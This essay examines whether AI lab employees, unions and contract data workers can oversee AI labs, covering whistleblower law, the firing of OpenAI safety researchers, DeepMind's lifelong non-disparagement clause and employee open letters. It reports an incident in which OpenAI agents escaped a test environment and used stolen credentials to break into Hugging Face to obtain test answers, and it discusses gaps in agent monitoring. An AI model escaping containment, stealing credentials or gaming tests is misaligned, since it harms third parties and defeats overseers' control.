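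SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly. It must be a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Gradual damage to many users' mental health would not qualify.

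If an employee meets the law's conditions and shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and normally pass the reports to their directors every quarter. A channel like this might have helped at Volkswagen, where some engineers knew about the cheating software for years before regulators exposed it.

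### An engineer sees something wrong

Suppose an engineer maintains the computers that run a lab's models. She notices that the software that records the lab's AI agents misses some of their actions at busy times. The lab plans to release a more capable agent next week, and the safety team has not replied to her messages.

In California, SB 53 probably does not protect a lab employee whose job doesn't include dealing with critical safety incidents. The test depends on her responsibilities rather than her department, so she would have a better argument if she were on call for security emergencies. Otherwise she must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers every employee but only for reports of suspected lawbreaking.

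SB 53 makes that general law more useful by requiring large labs to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If her lab has promised in its framework to record everything its agents do, she can report a suspected breach of SB 53, and the general law protects her. If the lab has promised only "appropriate monitoring", she may have nothing illegal to report. She probably isn't a lawyer, and she has a week to work out which situation she is in. Neither law clearly protects her if she goes to a newspaper instead of the authorities.

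An engineer who found a serious gap in a lab's monitoring would be better off in its Munich office than in San Francisco. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with the gap could be a breach. The EU Whistleblower Directive protects her if she has reasonable grounds for her suspicion, even if she turns out to be wrong. She could report it to the European Commission's AI Office, which has an anonymous online channel. She could go public if she reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases, or at once if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent. An engineer in San Francisco can use the same online channel, but European law might not help her if her American employer dismissed her for it.

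In London, she would not have to identify a broken rule, but she would have to show she reasonably believed that the fault was likely to endanger someone's health or safety and that reporting it was in the public interest. This is easier to show for a model that controls hospital equipment than for one that writes software.

The American bill fits her case best because it would cover any employee and would not require the danger to be illegal. But her lab could still argue that a gap in the records was not a "specific" danger until she could say what harm it might cause.

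### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

By 1 October OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company and that Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

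OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, but it did not give details or link the dismissals to METR. The company also denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required "a high degree of trust" (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)).

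The researchers gave different accounts of what lay behind the dismissals:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they had not done so.
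- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' joint letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

In the letter, published on 8 October, the three denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting what outside auditors could see. They also said that colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

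The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something OpenAI's rules did not allow. OpenAI could also have found real breaches that it would have overlooked in a less troublesome employee. To judge, an outsider would need to read the policies and messages and learn how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things.

OpenAI faced similar questions in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, and had written a memo criticising the company's security. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought this account looked bad for OpenAI if it was true and complete, but warned that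 readers had heard only one side.

California's new law might not help Korbak even if his account is right. SB 53 protects reports to certain officials, managers and colleagues, and METR is none of these. The "Right to Warn" letter proposed that staff be able to approach an independent organisation, but the law does not include this. A lab employee who assists an outside evaluator therefore depends largely on the lab's permission, and on both sides understanding that permission the same way.

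### A lifelong clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind on 20 October 2026 over its military contracts, after trying to raise the subject internally. According to Breese, a senior manager refused her request to discuss Google's contract with the Israeli government at a team meeting. She then posted news articles about the contract in internal channels. She says the company deleted any that contained the word "genocide", citing a policy against aggressive language.

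Liguori's contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She did so anyway, and published the employment agreement containing the clause. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but the possibility of it suing her was "different". In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she said that the limits employees imagine are not always the real ones, and encouraged others to speak out.

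Colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the rule to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which drew on Washington Post reporting.

In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson also said that Google had removed the post-employment part from its new contracts, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports. Existing contracts had not changed, though employees wanted them to. By 1 December the company was considering amending them too, according to Steinhorn.

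British law makes part of the clause unenforceable, because no contract can stop a worker from making a disclosure that the 1998 Act protects. But employees can't easily predict what a tribunal would protect, especially if they want to express an opinion rather than report a fact. One employee, quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

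An assurance from an executive is better than nothing, but Google could withdraw it more easily than it could reverse a change to the contract. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI weapons less than seven years after making it. The assurance also seems to apply only to people who have left, so current staff still risk dismissal if they criticise the company.

Liguori's resignation had more effect on the clause than on the military contracts she resigned over. Google could drop the clause without losing much, and defending it in public would have been embarrassing. Ending a military contract would have meant losing business and angering a government.

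The newer AI laws would have done little for Liguori's main complaint, even if they had applied in London. SB 53 excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and the AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The American bill would protect someone who reported that a lab had ignored a danger to public safety, but not necessarily someone who thought the work was wrong. Liguori could perhaps have argued under British law that Google's technology endangered people in Gaza, although it sets strict conditions for going to the press.

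### What may a lab keep secret?

The labs have good reasons to keep some information secret. A thief who learned how a lab protects its models could steal one, and a rival could copy an expensive training method. Safety research also produces dangerous information. If a tester published the exact questions that make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, it would help people who want to make one.

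William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He describes trade secrets as information about how a system works that would help a competitor replicate it. Confidential information is much broader and includes internal discussions and details of safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. A warning can usually leave out the trade secrets. For example, the public might need to know that a lab had cut its testing from six weeks to two, and that fact wouldn't help a competitor build a better model.

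Saunders's distinction does not fully cover dangerous findings. A way to switch off a model's monitoring might have no commercial value, but publishing it would still be reckless. A regulator or evaluator with secure systems is a better recipient than a newspaper. The public can still learn that a weakness exists and whether the lab has fixed it, while only the specialists see how to exploit it.

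Leaks can also make oversight harder. A lab that cannot trust its staff may share test results with fewer of them, leaving fewer people able to notice a problem. This is a reason both to punish careless disclosure and to give staff a reliable official channel, because people who have one are less likely to need to go to a journalist.

None of these arguments justifies a lifelong ban on criticism. A confidentiality agreement already covers secrets, and a former employee who calls a military contract immoral reveals nothing that a rival could use. A company might reasonably worry about unfair attacks from people who sound like insiders, but it can respond publicly, and defamation law covers damaging falsehoods. Staff speaking out is also often the only way people learn about potential harms, as a DeepMind employee told The Washington Post in remarks that Wilkins quotes.

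### What colleagues could add

Whistleblower laws mostly help after an employee has lost her job, when she must find a lawyer and may wait years for compensation. Colleagues can help earlier. In Britain, a worker can bring a fellow worker or a union official to a disciplinary hearing, even if the employer does not recognise a union. The companion can present her case and confer with her, but cannot answer questions for her.

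American employees generally have a similar right only if they have a union, and it covers interviews that might lead to discipline, not meetings called only to announce a decision. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him at a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. A union representative might have been too late to help by then, but could have attended any earlier interviews and asked for the accusations in writing.

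A union contract could have protected all three researchers better. American employers can dismiss most staff for any reason the law does not forbid, but union contracts usually require a good reason and let an arbitrator decide whether there was one. An arbitrator could examine OpenAI's evidence in private, check whether Wang had asked the IT staff to remove her access, and order the company to take someone back. German law offers a weaker safeguard in workplaces with a works council. The employer must consult the council before every dismissal or the dismissal is void, but the council usually cannot prevent it.

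Representatives can also make it harder to identify who raised a concern. If the engineer who found the gap in the monitoring records told a safety representative, the representative could raise it on behalf of the whole team. A union could also negotiate the removal of non-disparagement clauses for everyone, including junior staff who would not dare to refuse one when accepting a job. Google could not then restore the clauses on its own.

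Collective protection would also have gaps. A lab might refuse to show secret test results to an outside union official, and American law would exclude many senior researchers from the union. Members might also be reluctant to defend a colleague whose warning had delayed a release and reduced the value of their shares.

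## Do lab employees speak for the public?

A researcher who delays a dangerous release may protect millions of strangers but cost her colleagues money. People who want to give lab employees more power have to hope that those colleagues would still support her. Two episodes give some evidence of how lab employees act as a group. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had just fired. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of several labs asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development.

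### What staff know and what they own

Lab employees usually learn about a worrying test result before outsiders do, and they are better placed to tell a dangerous model from a faulty test. But outsiders sometimes notice a problem first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). It still took people inside OpenAI to explain that the intruders were models trying to steal the answers to a test.

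Some employees have also spoken up at their own expense. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Two colleagues who remained at the company publicly confirmed parts of what he said, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, so neither Hubinger nor Marks had an obvious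 financial reason to say this.

Nobody outside the labs chose their employees, and those employees are an unusual group. Someone who thinks that no company should build the systems these labs are developing is unlikely to apply for a job at one, and an employee who comes to think so tends to leave, as Coxon did. Coxon says that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but believe that their company should build these systems first because its rivals would be less responsible. That belief may be right, but people who have built their careers on it are poorly placed to judge whether it is.

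They are also very well paid, mostly in shares. OpenAI's stock-based pay averages about $1.5 million per employee, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, from the National Center for Employee Ownership, cites a Wall Street Journal finding that this is 34 times the average at 18 other large technology companies in the year they went public. A few very large awards can raise an average, so the typical employee may get much less.

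Anthropic was worth $965 billion when it filed for a share listing in June 2026, and Fortune (2026) expected the listing to make hundreds of its employees millionaires. At a valuation of $1 trillion, a millionth of the company is worth $1 million. Fortune (2026) reported in August that roughly 400 current and former SpaceX employees held stakes worth more than $100 million each when that company went public.

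Suppose an engineer holds $3 million in shares, and her lab is considering a six-month delay that would cut the share price by 10%. The delay would cost her $300,000, while a bus driver would get the same reduction in risk and lose nothing. The engineer may still favour the delay, since she would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, and a disaster traced to her lab could make the shares worthless. But shares give employees much more reason to prevent harms that would ruin the company than to prevent harms to other people that are never traced to it.

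Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, which the company says it will match (Fortune, 2026). Each co-founder would still keep about $740 million, based on the estimate of $3.7 billion each that Fortune quoted in January. The pledges are good evidence that these people want more than money. But donors still have an incentive to keep the share price high, because a higher price means more for the causes they care about. An employee who plans to fund malaria nets or AI safety research could feel that a delay was causing deaths.

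### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and the company's charter stated that its primary duty was to humanity. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in 2018. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she testified that she had believed the structure could resist pressure from investors, though it depended on managers keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

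On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The four were McCauley, the researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They told the public only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board, and he resigned from the company.

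Altman negotiated over the weekend to return but failed. Early on Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that it had hired him and Brockman, and OpenAI's board named its second interim chief executive in three days.

The staff replied with a letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces in full. They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, and had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories said they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. They would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned, appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according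 to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

The board held out at first, but Altman returned five days after his dismissal (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Their replacements were Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers, whom Fortune (2023) described as "considered more investor-friendly". In Hirschman's terms, the staff used the threat of exit as a form of voice, and it worked even though the board had the legal right to ignore them.

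### Loyalty, money or judgment?

Many of the staff admired Altman and did not understand why he had gone. Managers also encouraged their loyalty. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Wccftech, citing Business Insider, reported that some employees felt pressure to sign. As more people signed, a missing name would have stood out, most likely to Altman, the returning chief executive.

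Employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Shontell (2023) wrote that the sale was "as good as dead" without Altman. Shontell also understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped to draft the petition. Thrive kept working on the sale, assuming Altman would return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Few people wanted Microsoft's offer, though it looked safe. Employees told Business Insider that they disliked Microsoft's bureaucracy and feared losing money, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). At least one former employee called the threat to leave a bluff. The share sale later went ahead.

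Other signatories had considered what would happen to the company. Sutskever had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and then signed the letter opposing his own decision. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, thought that Altman set executives against one another, but she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety (news report reposted by SarkariForms).

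The signatures alone therefore cannot show how many people trusted Altman, how many wanted to sell their shares and how many were worried about safety. All three groups preferred saving OpenAI to letting it collapse. The directors had at least considered that collapse might be better, as a board with a duty to humanity perhaps should. Employees are poorly placed to consider this, because their salaries, shares and friendships depend on the company's survival.

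The directors may have been wrong. The four were unelected, and they never properly explained themselves to the people whose support they needed. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. But David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a non-profit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission.

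Whoever was right, the staff had disabled a safeguard meant to protect the public without seeing the board's evidence. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. OpenAI later closed both its long-term safety teams, including hers, and she left. Many of the people who had built the company and still defended its mission also left. In April 2025, twelve former employees told a court that OpenAI was abandoning that mission (Fortune, 2025). Later that month, former employees also asked California's attorney general to intervene against OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, 2025).

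### A letter that the chief executive signed

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They thought that the world might need a way to gain time, but that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, and did not call for an immediate slowdown.

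The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) described it in *Open letters about AI development*. Andrew Trask compared the first-day signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Trask's count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

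| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. Fore put OpenAI's workforce at about 4,000 in February, which would raise its share to nearly 9%, though the company has probably grown since. The figure of 10,219 appears to cover only DeepMind, but the signatories came from all over Google. Those 199 people are about 0.1% of all Alphabet employees.

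Even on generous assumptions, at most about a tenth of OpenAI's staff signed the 2026 letter, compared with 97% for the 2023 letter. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2023 letter concerned an emergency that threatened everyone's job, and the organisers in 2026 may have approached mainly senior researchers. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or never heard of it. Still, the difference suggests that lab employees unite more easily to save their company than to restrain their industry.

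The most prominent signatories were executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, OpenAI's chief research officer and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Altman did not sign it, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, but he told reporters that OpenAI had "helped participate in the language" (SmarterX, citing Bloomberg).

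Worker voice normally means telling an employer something it doesn't want to hear. Employees who signed the letters about military AI asked managers to give up contracts the managers wanted. *Pacing the Frontier* asked a government to do something that the managers of two leading labs already supported, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's managers. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the executives' involvement, writing, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026).

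The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* sets out the signatories' answer, which is that no lab can slow down alone, so it is consistent to ask for a rule that binds them all. Even so, the executives could have promised to slow down as soon as their rivals did, and the letter committed them to nothing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

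The executives also had commercial reasons to like the idea. Critics suspected big labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out, though The Next Web notes that nobody has proved this motive. A slowdown that applies to everyone can also suit whoever is ahead. When Amodei published his own plan for pacing AI in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that his company was winning the race and about to sell shares.

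Signing was riskier for some employees than for others. The day Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta's 62 first-day signatories were therefore closer to dissenting than Anthropic's. Across all the companies, 267 people signed anonymously, almost a quarter of the launch-day total, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026). The list names Coxon and Sofia Liguori, who had both resigned in protest by the end of October, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI had dismissed by then. OpenAI's head of safety also signed. Since people who disagree this sharply could all sign the same letter, outsiders can infer little from a signature about what the signatory would do when safety conflicts with their employer's plans.

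The letter's wording was broad on purpose. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, thinks fewer people would have signed it if the language had been stronger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI, accused the letter of "softpedaling" a level of danger that would get any bridge closed immediately.

The executives' signatures do, however, make the letter stronger evidence about the risk, because people who compete fiercely and have access to different internal results reached the same conclusion. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that such agreement among rivals was a warning worth attention. The letter is strong testimony about what insiders expect, but it does little to show that staff can restrain their managers.

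### Does the public want the same things?

No one appears to have published a survey comparing a representative sample of lab employees with the public on the same questions. The closest substitutes compare the public with AI researchers in general, many of whom work at universities.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 American AI experts in 2024. It drew the experts from authors and speakers at AI conferences.

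| Pew's question | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| More worried that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

The two groups want similar things from the government but expect very different things from the technology. Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work, so university researchers are a poor guide to what lab employees think. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Perhaps people in companies know more about the precautions there, or perhaps they find it uncomfortable to distrust their employers.

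Many AI researchers take extreme risks seriously. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. When the question was about the same outcome resulting from a human failure to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because the second question covers only one way the outcome could happen. Different people answered each version, and only about 17% of those contacted took part. The medians are therefore not a reliable estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

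Researchers and the public differ more on speed. In the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, about 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. In 2025 Gallup asked about 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Of these, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup's question mentioned the benefit of slower development, which probably increased support for caution, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the public is more cautious than researchers.

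The public also worries about different things. Pew found that 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts. *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention jobs. Its signatories may be right that losing control of AI is the more serious danger, but an elected representative of the public could hardly have left jobs out.

### The scientists of 1945

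Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Scientists on that project, who had no shares to protect, also tried to influence how others would use their work.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent a report to the War Department. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use against Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would make it harder to agree on international control and would set off an arms race. They did not claim to speak for the public. They said they had no authority on national policy and described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind knew nothing about.

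Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, disagreed. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb created.

In July the physicist Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, gathered about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. It urged him not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen the detailed terms of surrender and refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. The petition went up through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to it, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

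The Chicago scientists may have represented their colleagues fairly well. In a poll of 150 of them that July, only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The largest group, 46%, preferred a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender. The scientists' views were much further from the public's. Gallup found in August, after the bombing, that 85% of Americans approved of it. But people were judging an attack that seemed to have ended the war, and few had heard of any alternative.

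Franck's report warned that the Soviet Union could catch up within a few years, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. Once the public knew about the American bomb, many of the scientists lobbied Congress and gave public talks. They helped to defeat a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. The scientists had far more influence when voters and legislators could hear their evidence than when they were petitioning a president in secret.

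### Witnesses, not representatives

Of the four tests for an overseer, lab employees do best on the first, knowledge, although how much they know depends on the subject. The 2026 signatories were describing their own work. In 2023, most staff knew less than the directors about the question they were settling, because the directors had Sutskever's memo and the staff did not.

Lab employees do worse on independence. Executives signed both letters, and in both cases the employees' pay and prospects depended on people who would have known what they did. Only a few, such as Kokotajlo, visibly suffered for what they said.

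So far, lab employees have forced a change in a lab's leadership only when their demand matched what investors wanted. In 2023 they overturned a board's decision within a week, with the support of most investors and a large rival employer. They had less power in 2026, when they asked a government for help that it could refuse to give.

Whether lab employees share the public's interest depends on the danger. Everyone would lose if AI escaped human control, including the engineers who built it. But a lab employee and a call-centre worker can have opposite interests in how fast a lab automates office work, and the call-centre worker cannot vote the employee out. Lab employees therefore also fail the condition for contestable guardianship, which is that someone else can compete for their seat.

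Lab employees are best treated as witnesses. A court needs a witness to have seen something and lets others question the witness, but it does not need the witness to be typical of the population or free of bias. By that standard, employees' testimony is most credible when they give specific facts that would hurt their own finances, especially if someone at a rival lab confirms those facts. When employees argue about their company's survival, share price or leadership, they are an interest group, and outsiders should give their claims less weight.

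In July 1945 the physicist Edward Teller declined to sign Leo Szilard's petition on the use of the atomic bomb. He wrote that the accident of having built the bomb should not give scientists a voice in its use. He thought that responsibility belonged to the people, who could take it on only if they knew the facts. Szilard could have replied that the facts were secret and the bomb was nearly ready. Lab employees face the same difficulty when a model is due for release next week and the test results are confidential, so they need a regulator who can see those results and has the power to act in time.

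## Can data workers and the wider union movement oversee AI labs?

Data workers have less reason than lab employees to protect a lab's share price, because few of them are likely to own its shares. They also rate a model's answers, so they see many of its mistakes before customers do. But they usually work for a contractor, and a lab can say that their pay, complaints and union are matters for the contractor.

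Contract staff of all kinds have outnumbered Alphabet's own employees since 2018, according to Fortune (2025). *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) quotes an organiser's estimate that up to 12,000 people may work on Google's AI through seven to ten contractors.

### What data workers see

Labs use people's ratings to train a model to give more of the answers raters prefer. If a rater doesn't have time to notice that an answer is false, she may rate it highly, and training then makes similar errors more likely.

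Data workers may quite often be given tasks without the training or time to do them well. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those with a time allowance for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. The union helped run the survey, and unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer it, so the percentages may be too high for data workers in general.

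Suppose a rater working for a contractor has six minutes to compare two answers about a medicine, and both recommend a dangerous dose. She has seen the same mistake twice that week. She can mark both answers down and tell her supervisor, but she may never learn whether the lab fixed the problem or released the model anyway. A secrecy agreement may forbid her to tell a journalist, and California's SB 53 probably doesn't protect her because she is not the lab's employee.

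A contract rater also sees only part of a lab's work. Raters are well placed to spot false, hateful or badly reasoned answers, but a lab doesn't need contractors to test whether its model can break into computers.

Data workers have nonetheless exposed at least one serious problem. In February 2026, people who labelled video for Meta at Sama, an outsourcing company, told two Swedish newspapers that they had seen users of Meta's smart glasses having sex and going to the toilet. Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta, and Kenya's opened an investigation. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the story appeared, and Sama said 1,108 workers would lose their jobs, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

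Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, a former moderator who campaigns for African tech workers, suspected that Meta meant "standards of secrecy". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even though Meta did not dismiss anyone itself, workers at other contractors could easily conclude that speaking to the press is dangerous.

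### The moderators of Nairobi

In early May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated content for TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and decided to form Africa's first union of content moderators, according to Foxglove's *Looking back at the Nairobi content moderation summit* (2023). They have won their best-known victories since then in court.

Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions. A group of workers that grew to about 185 sued in March 2023. According to The EastAfrican, they said that Sama had dismissed them for organising a union and that they were then blacklisted at Majorel, the contractor that took over the work. They want $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*.

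Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company, but lost in the labour court in 2023 and on appeal in September 2024. These rulings matter well beyond Kenya because they let contract workers sue the company at the top of the contracting chain. They established that the moderators could sue in Kenya, but did not decide whether Meta was responsible for how Sama treated them. In November 2026 a Kenyan campaign group, the Oversight Lab, was still calling for compensation, as Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

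*Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal troubles to Kenya's president. In December 2024, President William Ruto told the company's representatives that the government had changed the law and that nobody could take them to court any more, according to the investigation's Italian version, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*.

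Under clause 11 of Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), an outsourcing company would have to answer any claim an employee makes under the employment contract, and could not defend itself by saying that another company benefited from the work. This would make Sama's position worse, if anything. The bill does not explicitly give Sama's clients immunity, but the investigation concludes that in practice it would free Meta and similar companies from liability.

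The Senate gave the bill its third reading in August 2025, and the investigation reports that parliament approved the changes in August 2026. Mzalendo, which tracks Kenyan legislation, lists no presidential assent. If the bill becomes law, workers will find it easier to sue the contractor and probably harder to sue the company that sets the contractor's targets and budget.

Moderators have also tried to organise across borders. In Nairobi in April 2025, workers from nine countries launched a global alliance of moderators' unions. UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance, demand safe working conditions* (2025) says the alliance will run joint campaigns, study the health effects of the work and seek to bargain with tech companies as well as contractors. Its members soon backed a set of mental-health protocols. Companies that can move work from Nairobi to another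 city have good reason to fear an alliance with members in both, but no law obliges Meta or Google to negotiate with such an alliance.

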